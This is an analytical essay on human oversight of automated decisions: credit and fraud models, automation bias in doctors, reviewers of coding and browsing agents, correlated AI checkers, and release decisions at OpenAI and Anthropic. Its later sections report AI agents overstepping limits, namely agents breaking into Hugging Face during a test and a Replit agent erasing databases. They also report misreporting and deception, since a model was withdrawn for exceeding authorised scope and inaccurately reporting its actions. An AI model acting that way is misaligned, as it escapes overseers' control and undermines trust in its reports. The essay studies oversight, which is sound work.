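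The people affected can also tell a board things about the harm that its data don't contain. The bank's customers might prefer 2,000 one-hour freezes to 200 two-day freezes, or the reverse, and directors who each have several bank accounts may guess wrong. But a customer panel leaves out the people the bank refused, and its most confident members may dominate it. The bank could also publish its limit and every breach, so that customers, journalists and regulators who had no part in choosing the limit can object to it.

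### Refusing to state a number

Some directors would rather not put a number on harm to people. Writing down that the bank will accept 1,000 wrongful freezes a month sounds callous, and the bank's lawyers may worry that the statement will be read out in court.

The usual reply is that a bank which refuses to state an acceptable error rate still sets one, because by using the model it accepts whatever rate of wrongful freezes the cut-off produces. Similarly, the lender's 10% cut-off implies how much worse a default is than a lost good customer, whether or not anyone there has discussed it. A bank that insists on zero wrongful freezes is also choosing a risk, because it can be sure of zero only by freezing no accounts, and then thieves will empty some of them. Directors who won't choose leave the choice to whoever set the cut-off, who was probably considering other things.

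The reply is right about that, but it doesn't show that the bank was entitled to choose the number alone. Even if the bank stays within 2%, it should still put things right for everyone affected by a wrongful freeze, and it could do so by paying each of them £50. At 1,000 wrongful freezes a month, this would cost £50,000 and give a team with a 1.9% rate a reason to keep improving.

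## Which skills oversight requires, and whether training supplies them

A 2% limit on wrongful freezes is of little use if the board can't tell whether its monthly report is accurate. Suppose the report gives a rate of 1.9%, but investigators have fallen behind and reviewed only half of the frozen accounts. The true rate could be nearly twice as high. A director without statistical training can discover this by asking how many accounts are still waiting for review. Estimating the true rate requires some statistics, and identifying the honest customers requires people who can read a transaction history. Because executives, validators and reviewers need different skills, a single AI course would probably leave most of the skill gaps unfilled.

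### What each role has to be able to do

Executives have to frame the decision before they see a model. At the lender, they should know that a score above the cut-off means a refusal, and that a default costs ten times as much as a lost customer. Without knowing these costs, they can't tell whether an error rate is good.

Executives also have to interpret error rates in light of the base rate, which is how common the thing the model looks for is. The loan model flags 80% of defaulters and 10% of good customers. When 5% of applicants would default, about 30% of its flags are right. Suppose the sales director proposes using it for existing customers, only 1% of whom would default. Of 10,000 such customers, it would flag 80 of the 100 defaulters and 990 of the 9,900 others, so only 7.5% of its flags would be right. It would prevent £400,000 of defaults but lose £495,000 in profit from good customers,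 so it would lose money at that cut-off even though its two error rates hadn't changed.

Willingness to stop a system depends partly on temperament, but an organisation can make the decision easier. A lender could switch to its old scorecard for one day each quarter. This would test the fallback and show executives that they can manage for a day without the model.

Validators need both statistical skill and knowledge of the business. Few people have both, so a validation team usually has to combine people who have one or the other. A statistician might find that applicants with round-number incomes default more often than the model predicts, and a former loan officer might know that brokers round incomes up. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, a shortage of talent and skills was the second-largest non-regulatory constraint on using AI.

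Reviewers mostly need information that the model didn't have, time to consider it and the authority to act on it, none of which is a skill. Gaube and colleagues similarly say that overseers can intervene only if they understand when to act and have enough control to do so. A course can help them understand when to act, but managers have to give them the control. Sending ten loan officers on a 20-hour course takes 200 hours. Spending those hours on review instead would give each of the 1,350 flagged applications almost nine more minutes of attention, though this would be a one-time gain.

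### Eight questions to ask about a model

An executive can find out a lot about the loan model, and about the people presenting it, with questions like these:

| Question | A good answer | A poor answer |
|---|---|---|
| What would happen without the model? | We'd have 500 defaults instead of 100, but we wouldn't turn away 950 good customers | It's 89.5% accurate |
| How many of the people it flags would have repaid? | About 70%, judging by the flagged applicants we approved at random | It catches 80% of defaulters |
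| What did you count as a default? | Three missed payments within two years, so we can't yet judge last year's loans | We tested it on real data |
| Where does it do worst? | People with short credit histories default twice as often as it predicts, so officers decide those cases | It performs well in every segment |
| Who tried to prove it wrong, and what did you change? | The validators found that too many of the training loans came from one broker, so we retrained it | The supplier has certified it |
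| What do the reviewers add? | They caught 30 of 50 planted errors and wrongly reversed 4 of 200 sound decisions | There's always a human in the loop |
| What result would make us stop using it? | More than 120 defaults on this year's loans, and we tested the old scorecard last month | We'd look into any problem |
| What don't you know? | How it behaves when interest rates are above 5%, because our data contain no such period | We're very comfortable with it |

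Most of the poor answers could be true. The model does catch 80% of defaulters, but the executive asked about the people it flags. An executive can notice this difference by paying attention, without using mathematics. The good answer about reviewers takes a little arithmetic. They reversed 60% of the wrong decisions and 2% of the right ones, a ratio of 30. If the model were wrong 10% of the time, they would need a ratio above 9 to correct more decisions than they spoiled.

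Staff who face the same eight questions every quarter will learn to produce answers that sound good. An executive can guard against this by sometimes asking to see the evidence, such as the validators' original report on the broker loans. The executive can also ask the developer and the validator separately where the model does worst. If one names short credit histories and the other names large loans, at least one of them may not have checked carefully.

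### Judging the experts who answer

An executive who can't check an expert's reasoning can still compare the expert's forecasts with the results. Suppose the lender has five loan models. Each quarter, its head of data science gives a range for the number of defaults under each model, meant to contain the actual number 80% of the time. After a year there are 20 ranges, and about 16 should have contained the actual number. If each range really had an 80% chance of being right and the results were independent, there would be only about a 3% chance that 12 or fewer were right.

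A score of 12 is therefore a reason to doubt the expert's confidence, but not enough to justify dismissing the expert, because a recession could make several forecasts wrong at once. The executive should also look at the width of the ranges, because a range such as "between 20 and 400 defaults" will nearly always contain the true number but is too wide to be useful.

Forecasts test only part of an expert's judgement. A data scientist may predict defaults well but never check whether the model treats recent migrants fairly. Directors who discuss their views with each other may notice such an omission, and discussion among peers seemed to help the executives who forecast Nvidia's share price.

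### What surveys show about executives' knowledge

British financial firms seem to know less about the AI models they buy than about those they build. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports on the latest survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, in which 77% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of the AI systems they had developed themselves but only 24% claimed it for systems from outside suppliers. For the latter, 81% relied on the suppliers' assurances and contracts. The most common difficulty in governing AI, reported by 54% of respondents, was applying model risk management principles to suppliers' models.

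A contract may let a lender recover money from its supplier, but it won't show whether the model suits the lender's customers. To test that, the lender can run the model on its own past applications and compare the scores with whether the approved borrowers repaid their loans. It needs the supplier's permission for this, but not the code, and should ask for permission before signing.

As in the 2024 survey, firms rated their own company-wide knowledge, so the figures are a poor guide to what their directors know. Consultancies survey directors more directly, but many also sell AI advice, so their results are more useful for suggesting what to investigate than as evidence.

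Academic research on executives' knowledge of AI has mostly examined whether it helps firms adopt the technology. *AI Literacy for the top management* (Pinski, Hofmann and Benlian, 2024) used LinkedIn data on 6,986 executives and found that firms whose top teams had more AI literacy paid more attention to AI and were better able to implement it. But an executive who is good at getting models into use can still fail to notice when one doesn't work. A LinkedIn profile is also a weak measure of this kind of judgement. Someone who adds "AI strategy" after a two-day course may look more literate than a former actuary who has spent years scrutinising risk reports.

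*Executive AI Literacy* (2023), an earlier study by the same researchers, examined leaders of unicorns, private start-ups worth at least $1 billion. These firms required AI skills mostly in executive jobs related to the product, and less in administrative ones. If banks hire the same way, the executives who promote a model will know more about AI than the finance and risk chiefs who are supposed to question it.

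*Measuring AI Leadership* (2026) comes closer to measuring the skills that oversight needs. It divides AI leadership into 36 kinds of behaviour in 11 groups, including how leaders evaluate AI-supported judgements, and gives initial evidence that the measure is valid. A good further test would be to give high and low scorers the same faulty model report and see who notices the fault.

### Trained doctors and wrong advice

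The usual remedy for a missing skill is a course, and a European firm could offer one to meet its weakened legal duty to support AI literacy. A trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, shows that much can still go wrong after such a course. Its 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, which covered what large language models (the technology behind chatbots) can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

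In a trial in the summer of 2025, doctors each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned half of the doctors to receive unaltered recommendations and the other half to receive recommendations with deliberate errors for three of the six patients. The trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), says that doctors earned points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and sensible next steps. The three doctors who marked the answers didn't know which group each answer came from.

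| | Unaltered advice | Advice with errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (95% interval −8.3 to −19.7) |
| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (95% interval −10.0 to −26.6) |

Both groups got unaltered advice on three of the patients. If they did equally well on those, the flawed advice lowered the reasoning score on the other three by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the drop was probably larger among the doctors who read the flawed advice.

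Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the results can't show whether it helped. Untrained doctors might have lost 40 points on the flawed cases, which would mean the training helped a good deal, or they might have lost the same 28. The trial shows only that trained doctors remain vulnerable, but that should still worry a hospital that relies mainly on training certificates as a safeguard.

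The trial was small, and half of the advice in the second group was wrong. So many errors might have made some doctors more careful. In ordinary work, where a good model is rarely wrong, they might check less and miss more of its errors. The doctors also reviewed single cases, so we can't conclude from the trial whether a course would help an executive judge a model from its overall results.

### What training seems to improve

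The evidence that training helps people use good advice is more encouraging. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes another trial in Pakistan, in which all the doctors had trained in using language models but only half could consult one during the test. Those who could scored 71.4%, and the others scored 42.6%.

The 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, did not require such a course. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, its 50 doctors scored 76% with a language model and 74% without one, a difference that could be due to chance. Training may not explain the much larger gain in Pakistan, because the doctors there scored far lower without the model, which left more room for it to help.

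The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the trained doctors who had access to it, so even they must have ignored or missed some of its good advice. After similar training, doctors can still trust a model too little when it is right and too much when it is wrong. A course that only makes people more suspicious would lead them to accept fewer wrong answers but also to reject more right ones.

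Some useful skills take little time to teach. In *Boosting LLM-assisted diagnosis*, radiology residents took a 10-minute tutorial on using a language model to interpret brain scans. Their performance improved, and they began to phrase almost all their queries as specific instructions. Their confidence also rose, which is good only if they became better at noticing the model's errors.

### How much experience protects a reviewer

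Knowing the subject may protect people better than knowing about AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

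| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists resisted bad suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still misrated more than half of the images with bad suggestions. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have rated 28 of the last 40 images correctly, or 70%. At the rates in the table, only the very experienced radiologists would have done slightly better than that on those 40 images, with about 71% correct, compared with about 64% for the moderately experienced and 62% for the inexperienced.

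The suggestions were simulated, and few hospitals would keep a tool that was wrong 30% of the time. But the ten correct suggestions at the start resemble how staff in many organisations first meet a new model, through a demonstration its developers have chosen carefully. A lender could include some of the model's known mistakes in such a demonstration.

Staff also need a way to gain the experience that oversight requires. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) warns that people who let AI do their thinking risk losing the skill and motivation to solve problems themselves. If new loan officers only see applications that already have a score, in ten years the lender may have nobody who can recognise a wrong score. The lender could have each officer decide some applications without the score, as practice, and accept that some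 of those decisions will be worse than the model's.

### Warnings on the screen

The Pakistani team's next trial varied what the doctors saw rather than their training. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 trained doctors six cases with recommendations from a newer version of ChatGPT, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw two signals. One was ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark, to give them realistic expectations. The other was an accuracy rating for each recommendation, shown with a traffic-light colour. The researchers calculated this rating by averaging the results from three language models of different families.

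The doctors with the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 13.9, so the benefit could be substantial or very small. This figure averages results for sound and flawed recommendations, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from catching errors. Because the doctors saw both signals together, the result also doesn't show which one helped.

The signals may work less well on errors that a chatbot makes on its own. The researchers put the errors into ChatGPT's advice themselves, so there was no particular reason for the other three models to make the same ones. Models that learned from similar text may make the same mistakes as the chatbot, and the signal would then be green. A doctor who has learned to rely on the colours could then be worse off than one who never had them. A hospital that wants to use such signals should test them on errors its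 own chatbot has made.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

A cheaper remedy is to have people commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. Psychologists call this a form of cognitive forcing, because it makes people think about advice they might otherwise just accept. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested it on 199 people, along with designs that made people wait for the advice or ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations of the advice did. But participants gave the most effective designs the worst ratings, so managers may struggle to get staff to adopt them willingly. Ibrahim and colleagues cite the same study for its finding that people who are less inclined to think hard are more likely to rely on AI too much.

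Recording a person's first answer also makes it possible to measure what their judgement adds to the model's. Suppose a loan officer's first answer differs from the model's in 100 cases, and later outcomes show that the model was right in 70 and the officer in 30. An officer who always switched to the model's answer would be right in 70 cases. One who switched in 60 of the 70 cases where the model was right, and kept their own answer in 15 of the 30 where it was wrong, would be right in 75. This officer's judgement adds five correct decisions per 100 disagreements, and the lender can decide whether those are worth the officer's time.

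*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people accepted AI advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong. Attempts to improve people's reliance on AI helped in seven experiments, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six, so an organisation can't assume that redesigning its review screen will help. Twenty of the experiments used novices, so the results may not hold for experienced loan officers.

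### Planting errors and giving feedback

Loan officers can wait a year or more to learn whether a decision was right, if they learn at all. Planting errors in their work, as is already done to keep airport screeners alert, lets loan officers learn the same day whether they caught them. Repeated practice with immediate feedback may help more than a one-off course because it continues on the job.

Suppose an officer reviews 150 files a week and one in 50 contains a planted error. The officer will see three planted errors a week and take about 17 weeks to reach 50. The lender must also mix in old applications whose original scores were sound, because an officer who rejects every score will catch every planted error. It should tell staff that some files are tests, and must ensure that a test file never leads to a real loan or refusal.

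Planted errors should resemble those the model makes. An income that is ten times too high is easy to plant, and officers will probably catch it, but they may still miss that the model underestimates the risk for everyone who works in construction. A high score on obvious errors would give the executive false confidence that officers can catch errors like the one about construction workers.

### Choosing reviewers by their record

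Planted errors also make it easier to choose reviewers, because the lender always knows the right answer, which nobody knew for the defendants whom bail judges detained. After each officer has reviewed 50 planted errors, the lender can tell one who catches 20% from one who catches 50%, because that difference is more than three times its standard error.

Smaller differences take far longer to establish. The lender would need to plant about 385 errors per officer to have an 80% chance of detecting that one officer catches 50% and another 60%. At three per officer each week, that would take about two and a half years. Planted errors can therefore help a lender find its weakest reviewers and retrain or reassign them, but not rank the rest. The lender could instead filter individual overrides, as Zalando did, without ranking anyone.

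### Practice for executives

Executives get even less practice than loan officers, and they may not hear for years that approving a model was a mistake. A bank could give them more practice by collecting 12 old validation reports, half of them for models in which the validators later found a serious fault. One report might give a model's accuracy but omit how well the bank would do without a model. Another might mention only in an appendix that the developer's manager signed off the tests. Each executive would decide alone whether to approve each model, write down their questions, and then learn what had happened. The bank should count sound models rejected as well as faulty ones approved, because otherwise executives could score well by rejecting everything.

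A bank could test whether this practice works by giving it to a random half of its managers and then testing all of them on six new reports. The other half would be the untrained group that the first Pakistani trial of flawed advice lacked. Akhtar and colleagues planned that trial with 25 doctors in each group and calculated that it could detect a difference of 8 percentage points. If managers' scores vary about as much as doctors' do, a bank could run a comparable test with 50 managers.

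## Whether the same oversight works for AI agents and frontier models

A bank can train its managers on old validation reports because it knows how each of those models performed. It would have trouble writing the same exercise for an AI agent, a system that uses tools such as a web browser to carry out a task in many steps with little human direction. US bank supervisors left agents out of their 2026 guidance, so a bank that wants to use one has to work out its own checks.

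Suppose the lender in the earlier example replaces its credit model with an agent that reads each applicant's documents, emails the employer, looks up the credit file and writes a recommendation. The credit model produced one score per applicant, which the lender could later compare with repayments. The agent produces a recommendation and a log of, say, 50 steps. If it gets each step right 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, about 40% of the logs will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Agents correct some of their own mistakes, so the share of wrong recommendations may be much lower, but a loan officer would have to read a lot of log entries to find the wrong ones.

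Many tasks that companies give agents are also open-ended. If an agent is told to settle a customer's complaint, two sensible managers may disagree about how well it did, and the lender has no ground truth to score it against. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that testers can't list every sequence of actions in advance, because developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions. They conclude that people have to watch agents as the agents run, but doubt that people can keep up. Agents produce plans and messages faster than anyone can read them, and users who must approve one action after another develop "approval fatigue" and stop looking closely.

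Some errors go unnoticed for days. Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, and that OpenAI didn't know until a week later. An agent that acts once every ten seconds would take about 60,000 actions in that time.

The overseer may also be less capable than the agent, because a company will most want agents for tasks they do better than its staff. The better the agent, the more selective a reviewer has to be for overrides to improve the results.

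### Checking code that has passed its tests

Programming is convenient for studying this because researchers can plant a defect and see whether anyone fixes it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each and a coding agent to do them. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and in the remaining two it had a silent defect, which the checks missed. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functionality.

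Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results, or 39%. The rate varied from 8% on one task to 75% on another, and rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Average confidence barely changed, from 4.17 out of 5 in the first round to 4.09 in the second. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants handed over faulty code, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5.

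In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks, but in only 35 did they produce evidence that could have exposed the defect. One task was to add up a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In five cases, participants had the revealing output on their screens but didn't realise what it meant.

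An executive who requires reviewers to tick a box marked "I am confident in this output" will therefore learn very little. Asking what they tested beyond the automatic checks would be more useful. Time spent was also informative, since people took an average of 10.8 minutes when they fixed a silent defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it.

Programming skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, although only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so enthusiasm about agents may be a poor basis for choosing reviewers.

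Seeing the agent fail made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence. If the pattern is real, planting an error in one file out of 50 would measure how alert reviewers are but do little to keep them alert.

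The tasks were short and had no real consequences, and one participant said they would have checked more carefully if the stakes had been higher. Real reviewers have more reason to be careful, but they also have longer code to read and other work to do.

### A clearer record of the agent's work

Reviewers might do better if they could see more easily what the agent had done. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tried to improve the display of a web-browsing agent called Magentic-UI. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm.

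The first study used the existing display, a long list of steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. The most common fault, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the participants noticed, and none of them then got the right answer.

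In the second study, the researchers compared three kinds of summary. When the agent's answer was wrong, people recognized this 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a text that cited its evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The researchers tested each kind of summary on different tasks, so the figures allow only a rough comparison. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart mostly showed the agent's plan, and an agent can have a reasonable plan but carry out a step badly.

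For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the list of requirements and linked each item to its evidence. Each participant judged eight answers, four with the old display and four with the new one. The percentages and averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report imply these counts:

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
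| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants caught errors about 15% faster but didn't catch any more of them, and they were surer of the wrong answers they accepted. One likely reason is that the display relied on the agent's account, so they saw a green tick even when the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met.

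With 12 people, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement in accuracy. Participants could also use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the displays. If a company's staff had to do every task themselves, the company would save nothing by using the agent.

### How developers supervise agents at work

Laboratory participants only have to find the error. To learn what people do when they also have deadlines, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly used software agents for professional work. Besides reviewing the finished code, the developers configured what the agents were to do before giving any instructions, agreed plans with them before work began, and watched them as they worked.

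Oversight work done in advance is the easiest for an executive to require. The interview study mentions an agent on the coding platform Replit that erased databases. If a company never gives its agent permission to delete databases, it doesn't need a reviewer who can stop a deletion in time.

When checking finished code, the developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, the same assumption that misled people in the experiment with silent defects. Mitchell and colleagues also report that developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. We can't tell from interviews how many errors these shortcuts let through. Twelve of the 17 developers also worked for the same company as the researchers. All 17 were experienced users, so less expert staff may cope worse.

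### Twice as many code changes

If weak oversight of AI agents did immediate damage, the damage should be visible at a company where AI writes most of the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double their output within a year. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes to the company's code.

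The average active developer's output doubled, from 21.2 proposed changes a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of changes as AI-written. The typical change also got larger, so developers hadn't simply split their work into smaller pieces. The share of changes that reversed an earlier one fell slightly, and He and colleagues found no sign of extra bug fixes in the two weeks after an AI-written change.

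This is the best evidence that the experiments understate how well oversight of agents works. It comes from 28 months of real work, and the company had a strong incentive to notice if its product stopped working.

Meanwhile, the share of the company's code changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. For every 100 changes at the start, there were 310 by the end. The number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99. People commented on about 65, up from 39, so they were working harder but reviewing a smaller share of the changes.

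One interpretation is that many changes had never needed human review, and that AI review replaced it without lowering quality. But somebody has to notice a fault before the company can reverse the change that caused it, and fewer people were now reading the code. He and colleagues warn that counts of reversals and follow-up fixes also miss defects, incidents and hard-to-maintain code. Their figures are much better evidence against a sudden collapse in quality than against a slow decline.

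The company was also an unusually favourable case, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and a lot of new code. Human review seems to have declined elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. By June 2026, reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on all changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on other changes.

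### When one model checks another

Companies have filled much of the gap with AI reviewers. In the survey behind *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), only 1% of developers had never used AI for review. A second model can catch the first one's mistakes, but it catches fewer if both tend to make the same ones.

Suppose an agent makes 100 errors, and each of two AI checkers misses 20 of them. If their misses are independent, the second misses 20% of the 20 errors the first missed, so only four get past both.

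Now suppose that ten of the 100 errors come from an ambiguous instruction that both checkers misread in the same way as the agent, so both miss all ten. Each checker also independently misses one in nine of the other 90, which brings its total to 20 as before. The number of errors that get past both is now 10 + 90 × (1/9)², or about 11.

| Number of checkers | Errors missed, independent checkers | Errors missed, shared misreading |
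|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 11.1 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 10.1 |

With a shared misreading, no number of similar checkers can bring the total below ten. In general, if each checker misses a share m of the errors and the correlation between their misses is r, the share that both miss is

m² + r × m × (1 − m).

With m at 20%, this is 4% when r is 0 and 20% when r is 1, where the second checker adds nothing. The shared misreading in the example corresponds to an r of about 0.44.

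Two models from the same developer, or trained on much the same text, are likely to misread some things in the same way. The extreme case is an agent checking its own work. Dissanayake and colleagues saw participants ask agents to do this, and warn that it can look like verification without adding any independent judgement.

A weaker checker that misses different errors may be more valuable than a second strong one. In the example, a person who missed half of all errors, but independently of the first model, would reduce the total from 20 to 10, slightly fewer than with the second model. But people who rely on the same passing tests as the model aren't independent of it. A simple rule, such as software that blocks any payment above £500, doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the instructions.

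A company can measure how often two checkers miss the same errors by planting 100 errors and counting how many get past both. If each checker misses 20, about four should get past both by chance. If 11 do, the second checker caught only nine of the 20 errors the first one missed, when its own score would predict 16. The company should also count false alarms, since each added checker can raise more of them.

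### Decisions to hold back a model at OpenAI

Executives at AI laboratories have to judge frontier models, the most capable ones, before anyone outside has used them, and with evidence that few outsiders see.

OpenAI held back its work several times in 2026. On 7 August it told Axios that it "cannot rule out" that its upcoming model, Astra, had "critical" cyberattack abilities. It expanded testing and paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI paused some work on models later that month, days after its rival Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down.

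OpenAI acted because its tests could not rule out a danger. This is sensible when a failure may be too rare or too well hidden for a test to find. A company that acts only once tests prove a danger can carry on whenever its results are inconclusive.

In late September the company went further and scrapped the October launch of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over concerns its researchers raised during testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the head of safety, Saachi Jain, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within the scope its user had authorised and whether it reported its actions accurately. Inaccurate reporting would have made it harder to catch the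 model exceeding its scope, because a reviewer who reads an agent's log relies on the agent's account of what it did.

An executive didn't need to understand how the model worked to make this decision. Comparing it with the previous model was enough, much as a lender can judge its credit model by comparing the results with those of lending without one.

Outsiders can't judge how well OpenAI applied its standard. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*), but news reports don't give a pass mark to compare with the model's results. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, November 2026). The company may have fixed the faults completely or accepted a narrow pass.

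### Outside review of Anthropic's research

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has given outsiders more information. It publishes reports on the risks of its models and lets METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, review some of these reports. For a review in March 2026, METR (2026) received the full text of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, including passages that Anthropic removed from the public version.

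These reviews also cover how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. If models help to build better models, each new one may arrive before the company has worked out how to test the last. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about this speed-up. METR criticised the sample size and question wording of a staff survey that formed part of the evidence. The report also relied heavily on unpublished evidence, only some of which METR had seen.

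Anthropic published another risk report in August, and METR's review of it (November 2026) found that it understated the acceleration. METR had better access by then. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, it used internal company data and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The published version leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative, which Anthropic withheld because it might help other developers speed up.

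Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration, which is met if the company either observes it or expects it. On 10 November, five days after METR published its estimate, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it had based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

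The review exposed a mistake that Anthropic's executives had either not noticed or not thought serious, but it took about three months. If research moves at twice its earlier pace, a laboratory makes as much progress in those three months as it used to make in six, so a reviewer who works at a constant speed falls further behind as research accelerates.

### Limits that work and limits a company interprets

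On a favourable reading, stated limits changed what the companies did. OpenAI gave up a launch that was weeks away. Anthropic had written its threshold to include expected acceleration, and declared it met without waiting for proof. Axios reports that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so their executives had strong reasons to avoid bad news. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra also describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use. Zillow's chief executive mentioned no such consequence of the company's two-point limit on profit and loss.

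A sceptic would point out that the companies wrote the limits, ran most of the tests and decided what the results meant. The terms "critical", "the bar" and "expected" all leave room for judgement. METR, for example, disagreed with Anthropic's August report after seeing more of the evidence. The same month, the two companies reached opposite conclusions about whether they needed to slow down. Their models may have differed, but their executives may also have interpreted similar evidence differently, as insurance underwriters do.

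Both readings fit what the public knows. Outsiders hear when a company withdraws a model, but probably not when executives decide an internal test was too strict and release a model that failed it. The announced cases show that limits can stop a release, but not how often executives dismissed them.

Judging METR by the Federal Reserve's three conditions for effective challenge, which are incentives, competence and influence, is fairer than simply calling it independent. METR does reasonably well on incentives because it isn't the developer, and on competence because it has specialists who understand the models. Its influence is weaker because it depends on the companies for access and, although it can criticise a risk report, it can't keep a model off the market.

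A laboratory could settle some of the doubt by publishing the pass mark for each important test before running it. An outside reviewer with access to every result could then announce whether the model had passed, even if the evidence had to stay secret. Executives could still release a model that failed, but they would have to explain their decision publicly.
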